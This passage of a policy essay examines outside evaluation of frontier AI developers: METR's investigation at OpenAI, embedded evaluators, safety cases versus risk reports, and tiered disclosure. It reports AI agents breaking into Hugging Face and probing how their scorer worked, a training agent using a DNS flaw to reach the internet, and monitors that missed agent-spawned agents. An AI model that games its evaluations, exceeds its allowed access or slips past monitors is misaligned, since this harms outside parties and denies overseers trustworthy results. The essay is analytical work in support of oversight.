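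METR could describe the scope and terms of its work freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR states on the first page that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

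The two published accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, although it also discusses the agents' interest in the scorer. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the motive. The two explanations suggest different risk scenarios. A company can respond to answer theft by keeping the answers out of reach, but if its models investigate how they are judged and practise altering the evidence, it has reason to doubt its other tests as well.

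### Publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, later argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their judgements. She thinks much of the talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature. In her view, companies' statements about loss of control are still too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

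It is hard to say what observation would disprove Anthropic's claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". A more precise claim would be that monitors run on every test in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools, which OpenAI has required since the incident. One such test without monitors would disprove that claim. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists, who come up with hypotheses about risk and look for evidence, and less like auditors of a finished argument.

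She gives three reasons for making that evidence public:

- Companies can learn from one another. Sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so they mostly rely on what others publish, which is rarely detailed enough to copy.
- Scientists outside the companies can join the argument about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from rapid development, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
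- Outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous one from one that a company picked because it was friendly.

The last reason is the strongest for risk scenarios. Readers can't tell from the verdict "low risk" alone which scenarios the evaluator considered. If they can also see the evidence, they might think of another explanation for it, and so of another scenario.

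One difficulty with her first reason is that companies make many of their redactions to stop competitors from learning, as Anthropic did in METR's October study of its research. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and says METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation. She still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. That seems optimistic when readers get 30 raw passages from more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they get enough to argue with METR about the agents' motives.

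### Evaluators who stay

METR investigated at OpenAI after the incident, while *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, proposes having outside evaluators in place beforehand. Developers would give these evaluators, who would normally work in the company's offices, access comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks.

The case rests largely on two short trials, the second of which was the investigation at OpenAI. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found that the system completely missed the work of agents started by other agents, and Anthropic fixed this within a day. METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

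The incident at OpenAI also shows why outsiders need to ask what a reported figure covers. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the July tests. A company can monitor nearly all of one category of activity and none of another. An evaluator inside the company in June could have asked for a list of everything the monitors didn't cover. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be a generous test, since OpenAI had already improved its monitoring with hindsight.

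GovAI's proposal answers seven questions about how to design such an assessment.

| Question | Main options | What GovAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can reach, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Testing live systems, talking to staff, reading records | All three, with reasons from the company for any refusal |
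| How long do they stay? | A fixed time, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus a targeted investigation after a serious incident |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | The parties agree all four before work starts |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
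| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also a government body if these fail |

These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI. The evaluators would keep editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would tell readers whether the cuts affect their conclusions. The company would have to publish how it plans to act on each recommendation or why it declined.

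The three minimum areas do not include the choice of risk scenarios. Evaluators would mostly examine whether safeguards work, but they could also read safety cases, board minutes and records of model release decisions, attend meetings and interview staff, any of which might reveal a dropped scenario. Even with this access, they could miss problems. METR's employee was at Anthropic in March, before anyone there had noticed the January incident involving Claude Opus 4.6.

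Companies have reasons to hesitate before embedding evaluators, who pick up trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing them, and whose notes can end up in court. A US federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. GovAI suggests giving evaluators company laptops, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before working for a competitor. Staff might also move awkward conversations elsewhere, and evaluators who share an office with them for months might become too friendly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts this risk by keeping at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant, but it employs them itself.

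Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei promised ongoing access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support but made no commitment. The METR team that Anthropic announced in October is the clearest sign of a commitment leading to continuous work. OpenAI's six-day investigation came before Altman's commitment and covered a single incident.

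### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Access achieves little if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those 211 as significant risks.

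For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% counts a company as not responding even if it quietly fixed the problem or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, so it isn't the share of findings that companies ignored. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and it now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes would be hard to classify, because OpenAI presents them as responses to the incident and METR's agreement excluded fixes. The study therefore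 supports the narrower but still troubling conclusion that, in most cases, outsiders can't tell whether a warning changed anything.

GovAI's requirement for a published response to each recommendation would help with that. (Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not independent.) *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further by proposing that a company document and justify its corrections, and that the evaluators then test the system again, including for new faults caused by the corrections.

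### Payment, selection and scarce expertise

METR took no fee, as usual, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. METR can't pay salaries with model access, so the access is less of a temptation than a fee. But few non-profits could have bought as much analysis, so in practice the company under investigation determined how thorough the investigation could be.

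METR's investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. Refusing payment does not remove an evaluator's dependence on being invited, but a legal right of entry would reduce it.

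Letting the developer choose its reviewer is a bigger problem than payment. OpenAI had already worked with METR on several evaluations, and it could have chosen someone less demanding or nobody at all. GovAI notes that if reviews are at a company's discretion, the company may invite evaluators when it expects good news. That concern hardly applied to OpenAI in July, because the break-in was already public, but it could well apply to a review that no incident has forced. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than people.

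Excluding everyone with ties to the industry might leave almost nobody to do the work. GovAI considers such a rule impractical and prefers disclosure, staff rotation and waiting periods before people change employers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some critics have also attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The small field is also short of money. An evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing models responsibly on unpublished software flaws would mean paying $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each one.

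Inside access was worth the loss of independence for the questions METR answered. A completely independent team without the transcripts could not have established how 1,200 agents cooperated or what they were trying to do, and METR disclosed its terms so that readers could take them into account. The trade looks much worse for the questions OpenAI excluded, such as why a warning in May did not reach the people handling the outage in July, and whether the new safeguards are good enough. Because the answers could reflect badly on managers as well as models, these are the questions for which the public most needs an investigator the company did not choose.

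*Key Institutional Considerations* describes a separate body that would approve and oversee evaluators and receive their full findings, including the confidential parts. If such a body could also set the scope of an investigation, a developer would find it harder to keep its own decisions out of it. Evaluators would still have to find people with the necessary skills, and at OpenAI in August there were three of them.

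## Proposals for what developers should have to disclose

Because so few evaluators are available, much depends on what a developer has to write down before they arrive. Rules could require the developer to argue that its model is safe, to gather the evidence for and against serious risk, or to estimate the risk so that a regulator can compare it with a limit. Each proposal has supporters, and the supplier attack invented for the EU code is a fair test of all three.

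In that example, staff dropped the scenario of an attack through a company that supplies control software to many electricity companies, because they trusted that company's security. The scenario had a 0.02% yearly chance of killing 50,000 people. They kept the scenario of a direct attack on individual electricity companies, which had a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000.

### Arguing that the model is safe

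A safety case has to be an argument that its makers can defend, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The makers start with a broad claim, such as "nobody will cause a deadly blackout with this model", and break it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. The company in the example might use these:

- The model's safeguards stop almost every attempt to attack an electricity company. Hired hackers have tested this.
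- An attacker who got past the safeguards would probably not cause a long blackout. Power engineers have estimated the chance.
- Attackers have no other realistic way to cause a blackout with the model.

The supplier attack makes the third claim false. If the company leaves that claim out, a careful reader can see, without knowing anything about electricity, that the other two don't support the conclusion. If the company includes it without evidence, the reader can ask for evidence. In Anthropic's August report, the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient" plays the same role as the third claim.

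A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a reviewer objects that nobody examined the supplier's security, the developer has to show that it is good enough to justify going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with any future rules.

Touzet and colleagues point out that people who write safety cases do not try to build a comprehensive set of scenarios or estimate how likely and severe each harm is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, not be replaced by them. The third claim above would then be supported by a list of the routes that staff had considered, with reasons for the ones they excluded. Without such a list, the claim is only an assertion.

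In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents.

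In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and release to customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release. An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. As with a safety case, OpenAI carries the burden of proof, but its own people decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

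An incident that September shows how hard it can be to find a flaw in a safety case by reading it. On the 20th, an agent that OpenAI was training found a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. A safety case that relied on keeping the agent off the internet would have failed, and a reviewer would have needed to know the network's DNS settings to see why. OpenAI's monitors detected the incident within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

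The monitors worked even though someone had overlooked the route. Developers can make a safety case more convincing by explaining how staff would find out that one of its claims was false, and how quickly they could act. This works for an agent inside the company's own network, but much less well for the supplier attack, because the first sign of trouble might be the blackout.

### Setting out the evidence on both sides

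Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues instead for a document that brings together the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It should include all significant non-public information that would help readers estimate the risk, but its writers wouldn't have to give their own estimate.

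The supplier attack could appear in such a report as a risk that the company had too little evidence to rule out. But staff who dropped it in one meeting might not think it significant enough to include, much as they might not count it as a "key decision" under the EU code. The interviews are more likely to reveal it, because someone who was at the meeting and disagreed could mention it. The interviewer would be the first person in a position to notice. Ideally, Redwood would have the interviews done by a team of outsiders with employee-level access and no financial ties to the company, working outside its management structure. A second group of outsiders would review the result and could ask for more information.

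Redwood prefers this form mainly because of its effect on the people who write it. Researchers assigned to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, and Redwood expects the company to press them to make the model look as good as possible. Redwood also thinks a company that couldn't make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. It adds that experts disagree so much about the risks that collecting evidence is more useful than defending one conclusion. It also considers companies' safety policies too weak and vague for compliance to mean much.

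There is now some evidence against the prediction that companies won't stop. On 28 September, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The training pause was under way at the time. OpenAI gave something up in both cases, so a flat prediction that no company would hold back looks wrong. But shelving one model and pausing for eleven days are much smaller sacrifices than stopping until a model is proven safe.

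The claim about researchers' thinking is plausible, but Redwood offers no experiment to support it. A commenter on the essay doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Anthropic's experience partly supports this doubt. Anthropic called its August report a risk report, yet it built one section from eight claims, and a review by its own model found part of that section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Who writes the document and who can add to it probably matter more than its title.

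### Redwood's objection to its own proposal

Redwood argues that developers should have to show that going ahead is safe, and that a risk report that merely collects evidence gives the impression that they don't have to. The evidence will probably be thin and unclear, and companies can hide whatever looks bad or avoid looking for it. The same evidence could then support saying "the company can't show that this is safe", which sounds like a reason to pause, or "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue.

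Redwood Research agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, and that people should object if the developer of a highly capable model can't make a case that its risk is low. But it doubts that insisting on safety cases would achieve this. It expects that companies would write bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws wouldn't prompt strong action. Employees might also become less likely to look for evidence of risk. Redwood would instead have developers say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

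This reply is persuasive about known risks. Evidence that a model deceives its users, for example, would probably alarm more people than a complaint about the quality of a company's argument. The reply is weaker for scenarios the company has missed. If nobody studied the supplier attack, the company has no evidence of danger to report, and readers may take the silence as reassurance. Requiring the company to justify the third claim in the safety case would at least make it explain why it had stopped looking for more scenarios.

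Redwood's combined version keeps this advantage if the safety case inside the report has to cover completeness. It also needs a reader who can refuse permission to release the model. At present, a company can release its model even if it fails to persuade METR, whichever kind of document it wrote.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

Touzet and colleagues describe a third arrangement as one option. A regulator would require developers to model risks scenario by scenario, accounting for how one failure makes another more likely, and independent experts would audit these risk models. The regulator would then compare the results with risk limits it had set in advance to decide whether to certify the AI model for deployment. Companies that follow the EU code write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they would lose considerable control under this option.

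Suppose the regulator's limit is a 0.01% yearly chance that a model contributes to at least 10,000 deaths. The company submits only the direct attack scenario, which kills 5,000, so its estimate for disasters of at least 10,000 deaths is zero and the model passes. With the supplier attack included, the estimate would be 0.02%, twice the limit, and the model would fail.

A safety margin might not help, because if the regulator doubled every estimate, the company's zero would still be zero. The regulator could instead add a fixed amount for scenarios that nobody had listed, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The company would still pass if that amount were 0.005%, but above 0.01% every model would fail, including those from developers with complete lists. The regulator would have little evidence for choosing any particular figure.

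The regulator sees only that the result is under the limit, so the auditors are better placed to notice a missing scenario. They could check every calculation in the risk model and find nothing wrong, so they would have to list the ways a blackout could happen themselves or ask for the scenarios the company discarded. They would also have good reason to be suspicious. Leaving a scenario out of any risk report makes the company look better, but under this system it could also turn a refusal into an approval to launch a product.

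Uncertain estimates are also hard to compare with a limit. If the true chance of the supplier attack could be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.2%, a range that includes the limit of 0.01%, the regulator has to decide how cautious to be before it can judge whether the risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues want developers to report this uncertainty openly and to collect experts' judgements with structured methods that check how accurate those experts tend to be. Even so, the nuclear regulator disowned a total risk estimate that was based on much better data than AI developers have.

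The third option's main strength is that it makes somebody decide publicly how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues leave the limits to policymakers because they think the choice calls for democratic deliberation. OpenAI has also moved some way towards this idea. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. He acknowledges that the leading companies now largely set their own rules.

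### Models that only the company uses

A rule that takes effect at release would never apply if the company in the example never released its model. Criminals couldn't sign up to use the model, but they could still steal it, or an AI agent working for the company could break into someone else's systems without any human attacker, as OpenAI's did in July.

OpenAI's staged process shows how much can happen before then. Once a model leaves the isolated research environment, employees use it for real work and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model can now directly affect the systems the company builds and runs. Staff first test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past programming work to see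 how the model tends to behave. Lehane writes that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model.

Most public documentation comes at release, when OpenAI publishes a system card for its leading models and has outsiders test the most capable ones. Before then, the public may hear about incidents. Any employee can propose disclosing one, and the internal advisory group settles any disagreement. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It would not seem to cover thieves who used an unreleased model to attack the electricity supplier.

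The proposals differ more on unreleased models than on released ones. Touzet and colleagues would have regulators compare risk estimates with limits when they certify a model for deployment, so a model used only inside a company wouldn't be checked unless regulators counted staff use as deployment. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation would start earliest, during training. Redwood Research's proposal would cover the company as a whole, so its reports wouldn't depend on a release.

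Redwood is also sympathetic to waiting until models pass a particular capability level before requiring the full version. One possible trigger is AI that makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Another is AI that would be a reasonable hire for some entry-level technical jobs by 2024 standards. A company would often know it had reached these points before outsiders did, so someone would need the right to check. Redwood also considers an earlier trigger, when nobody can confidently rule out catastrophe with reasoning outsiders can follow, and thinks every frontier developer has already reached it. Whichever trigger is used, Redwood wants companies to practise now, even if they initially keep the right to block an outside review.

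OpenAI has since brought in outsiders who could look at models before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover how to set the scope of their work and resolve disputes. For the supplier attack, the scope matters most, because evaluators could find every safeguard working without asking which attackers the company had in mind.

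### Evidence before release

Two days later, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which combines elements of all three designs. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include no safety evidence before release, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no definitions of acceptable harm and risk, weak controls on training and internal use, and no government power to restrict or halt a deployment.

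The UK already has an expert body, the AI Security Institute, which tests models and researches their risks. But the committee notes that the institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. It therefore has no guarantee of seeing new models before release or hearing about incidents. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the company to act.

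The last problem matters when a company has left out a scenario. If the institute's staff thought of the supplier attack themselves and the company refused to analyse it, they could only try to persuade the company. If they had the power to halt deployment, they could insist on an answer. They would still have to think of the scenario first, so a rule requiring evidence before release would be more useful if it covered the routes a company had excluded as well as the tests it had passed.

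The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It suggests that the UK may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules, digital rights, criminal law and international agreements. A general duty like this could encourage companies to search for unfamiliar scenarios, because a company that had never considered the supplier attack might struggle to show that it had tried to prevent it. It could also discourage companies from writing down scenarios they decided not to address, in case a court later read them.

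Most of the developers that concern the committee are American or Chinese and outside the UK's legal reach. Britain could require safety evidence from companies that want access to its market, but it could hardly control how a company in California uses a model internally. The committee plans to examine international measures next and has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

### Whether a published scenario helps an attacker

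Publishing a risk scenario can help attackers as well as critics, because both need to know the steps to a harm and where a barrier might stop it. The *Reactor Safety Study* could publish failure rates because publishing them doesn't make valves fail more often. But a criminal who reads that one barrier is weaker than the others can concentrate on it. Even scenarios with no human attacker aren't entirely safe to publish, because AI agents may read them too. Some of the agents in the July incident had read a paper about their own benchmark.

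Some invented figures show what is at stake. The 0.02% for the supplier attack could come from a 2% yearly chance that a capable group tries, a 10% chance that the model helps it to find a serious flaw, and a 10% chance that the flaw then causes the disaster. That gives 10 expected deaths a year. Full publication might double the number of attempts and tell attackers what sort of flaw to look for, doubling their chance of finding one. It would also warn the electricity companies, whose repairs might halve the final chance:

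4% × 20% × 5% = 0.04%, or 20 expected deaths a year

Publishing the analysis would then have doubled the danger, even after the repairs.

The company could instead publish only one sentence, saying that it considered attacks through shared software suppliers but excluded them because it trusted the suppliers' security. Capable groups already know that such attacks are possible, so this would not change the first two chances. If the warning led to modest repairs that cut the last chance from 10% to 8%, expected deaths would fall from 10 to 8. Different assumptions would give different answers. If attackers already understood the method, for example, full publication might prevent more deaths than it caused. But most of the danger comes from the details, and outsiders get much of the benefit for scrutiny just from knowing that the scenario exists.

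Critics of disclosure could argue that a list of dropped scenarios is unusually dangerous because it shows attackers where a company has built no defences. This is a good argument against publishing the full analysis of each scenario, but a weaker one against naming them. Companies usually drop a scenario because they consider it too unlikely to deserve analysis, in which case revealing it should do little harm. A scenario that would do serious harm if revealed should probably have been analysed. The exception is a scenario that is unlikely only because nobody outside the company has thought of it. The company then has a strong reason to keep it from the public, and an equally strong reason to show it to a regulator, since attackers may have the idea too.

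Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding misuse scenarios. A description of how criminals might black out a city gives nobody much commercial advantage. The company's estimate of how well its model finds software flaws is more sensitive, particularly before release, because competitors could learn from it how advanced the model is.

Redwood Research would let companies remove important intellectual property that has little to do with risk, and possibly very dangerous information, under a redaction policy that they publish beforehand. If a cut hides something that readers need to understand the risk, the company would have to flag it. The difficult cases are those where a trade secret is itself the evidence, as in METR's October study of research at Anthropic. The company would have to disclose such a cut, but the public still wouldn't see the evidence.

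### Different versions for different readers

The usual answer to these dangers is to give different readers different amounts of detail. For the supplier attack, it might work like this.

| Reader | What they see | What they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A sentence on the scenario, the general reason for excluding it, and who outside the company has read the rest | That trusting the supplier may be a mistake |
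| Electricity companies and the supplier | The kind of flaw involved, and the defences that staff assumed | That the real defences are weaker |
| Regulator | The full scenario, the estimates and the record of the decision | That including it would change the decision on release |
| Auditors or embedded evaluators | All of that, plus internal messages, tests and conversations with staff | That the record itself is incomplete |

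Current proposals mostly neglect the second row. Lehane supports a duty to notify organisations promptly after a model has breached their security and seriously affected their systems or data. A warning beforehand would be more useful to the supplier. The company excluded the scenario because of a belief about the supplier's security, so the supplier is also one of the few readers that could correct the staff's mistake from direct knowledge.

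Tiered disclosure deals fairly well with the security risk. Documents kept in a locked room are much less useful to criminals than those published on a website, and OpenAI plans a secure environment on its own premises for its embedded evaluators. Every additional reader could still leak something. Lehane wants the US federal government to set common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. This would help, though strict standards could exclude small organisations with unusual expertise.

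Confidential readers may also learn less than intended. Redwood worries that a company with embedded outsiders would share damaging information less freely among its own staff, in case the outsiders put it in a report. The company could then know less about its own risks than before. Redwood guesses that evaluators would be less likely to leak than employees, but a company may not agree.

The public's biggest loss is the chance to contribute knowledge that the chosen readers lack. If six reviewers see the full record and each has an independent 10% chance of realising that the supplier's security is poor, there is a 47% chance that at least one will notice. If the company also published its one-sentence exclusion, 200 power engineers might read it. Even if each had only an independent 1% chance of noticing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The engineers know less about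 the model, but there are many more of them and some have worked with the software.

That advantage disappears if the mistake is in the details. If staff misread the supplier's test results but published a sensible reason for excluding the scenario, 200 engineers reading only that one sentence couldn't detect the error, though the six reviewers might. The public also couldn't tell whether the reviewers had looked at those results or accepted the company's account of them.

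People outside the top tiers lose some political influence too. They can't easily argue about whether a 0.02% chance of 50,000 deaths is acceptable if they only know that a regulator has approved the model. They also can't criticise a regulator that read about the supplier attack and did nothing. The third design has an advantage over a confidential safety case here, because people could argue about a published limit on risk even if the scenarios stayed secret.

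To reduce these losses, Redwood suggests having outside reviewers comment publicly on whether each redaction was reasonable and whether it removed important evidence. It also suggests letting several groups review a nearly unredacted report. These groups would be chosen for their range of views, through a process anyone could inspect. To qualify, a group might have to put down a large deposit, collect signatures or get a government's nomination. It would also have to show that it could keep secrets, and its members might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years.

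Under the same assumptions, increasing the number of reviewers from six to twelve would raise the chance that at least one noticed the problem from 47% to 72%. The gain would be smaller if all twelve had the same training and trusted the same suppliers.
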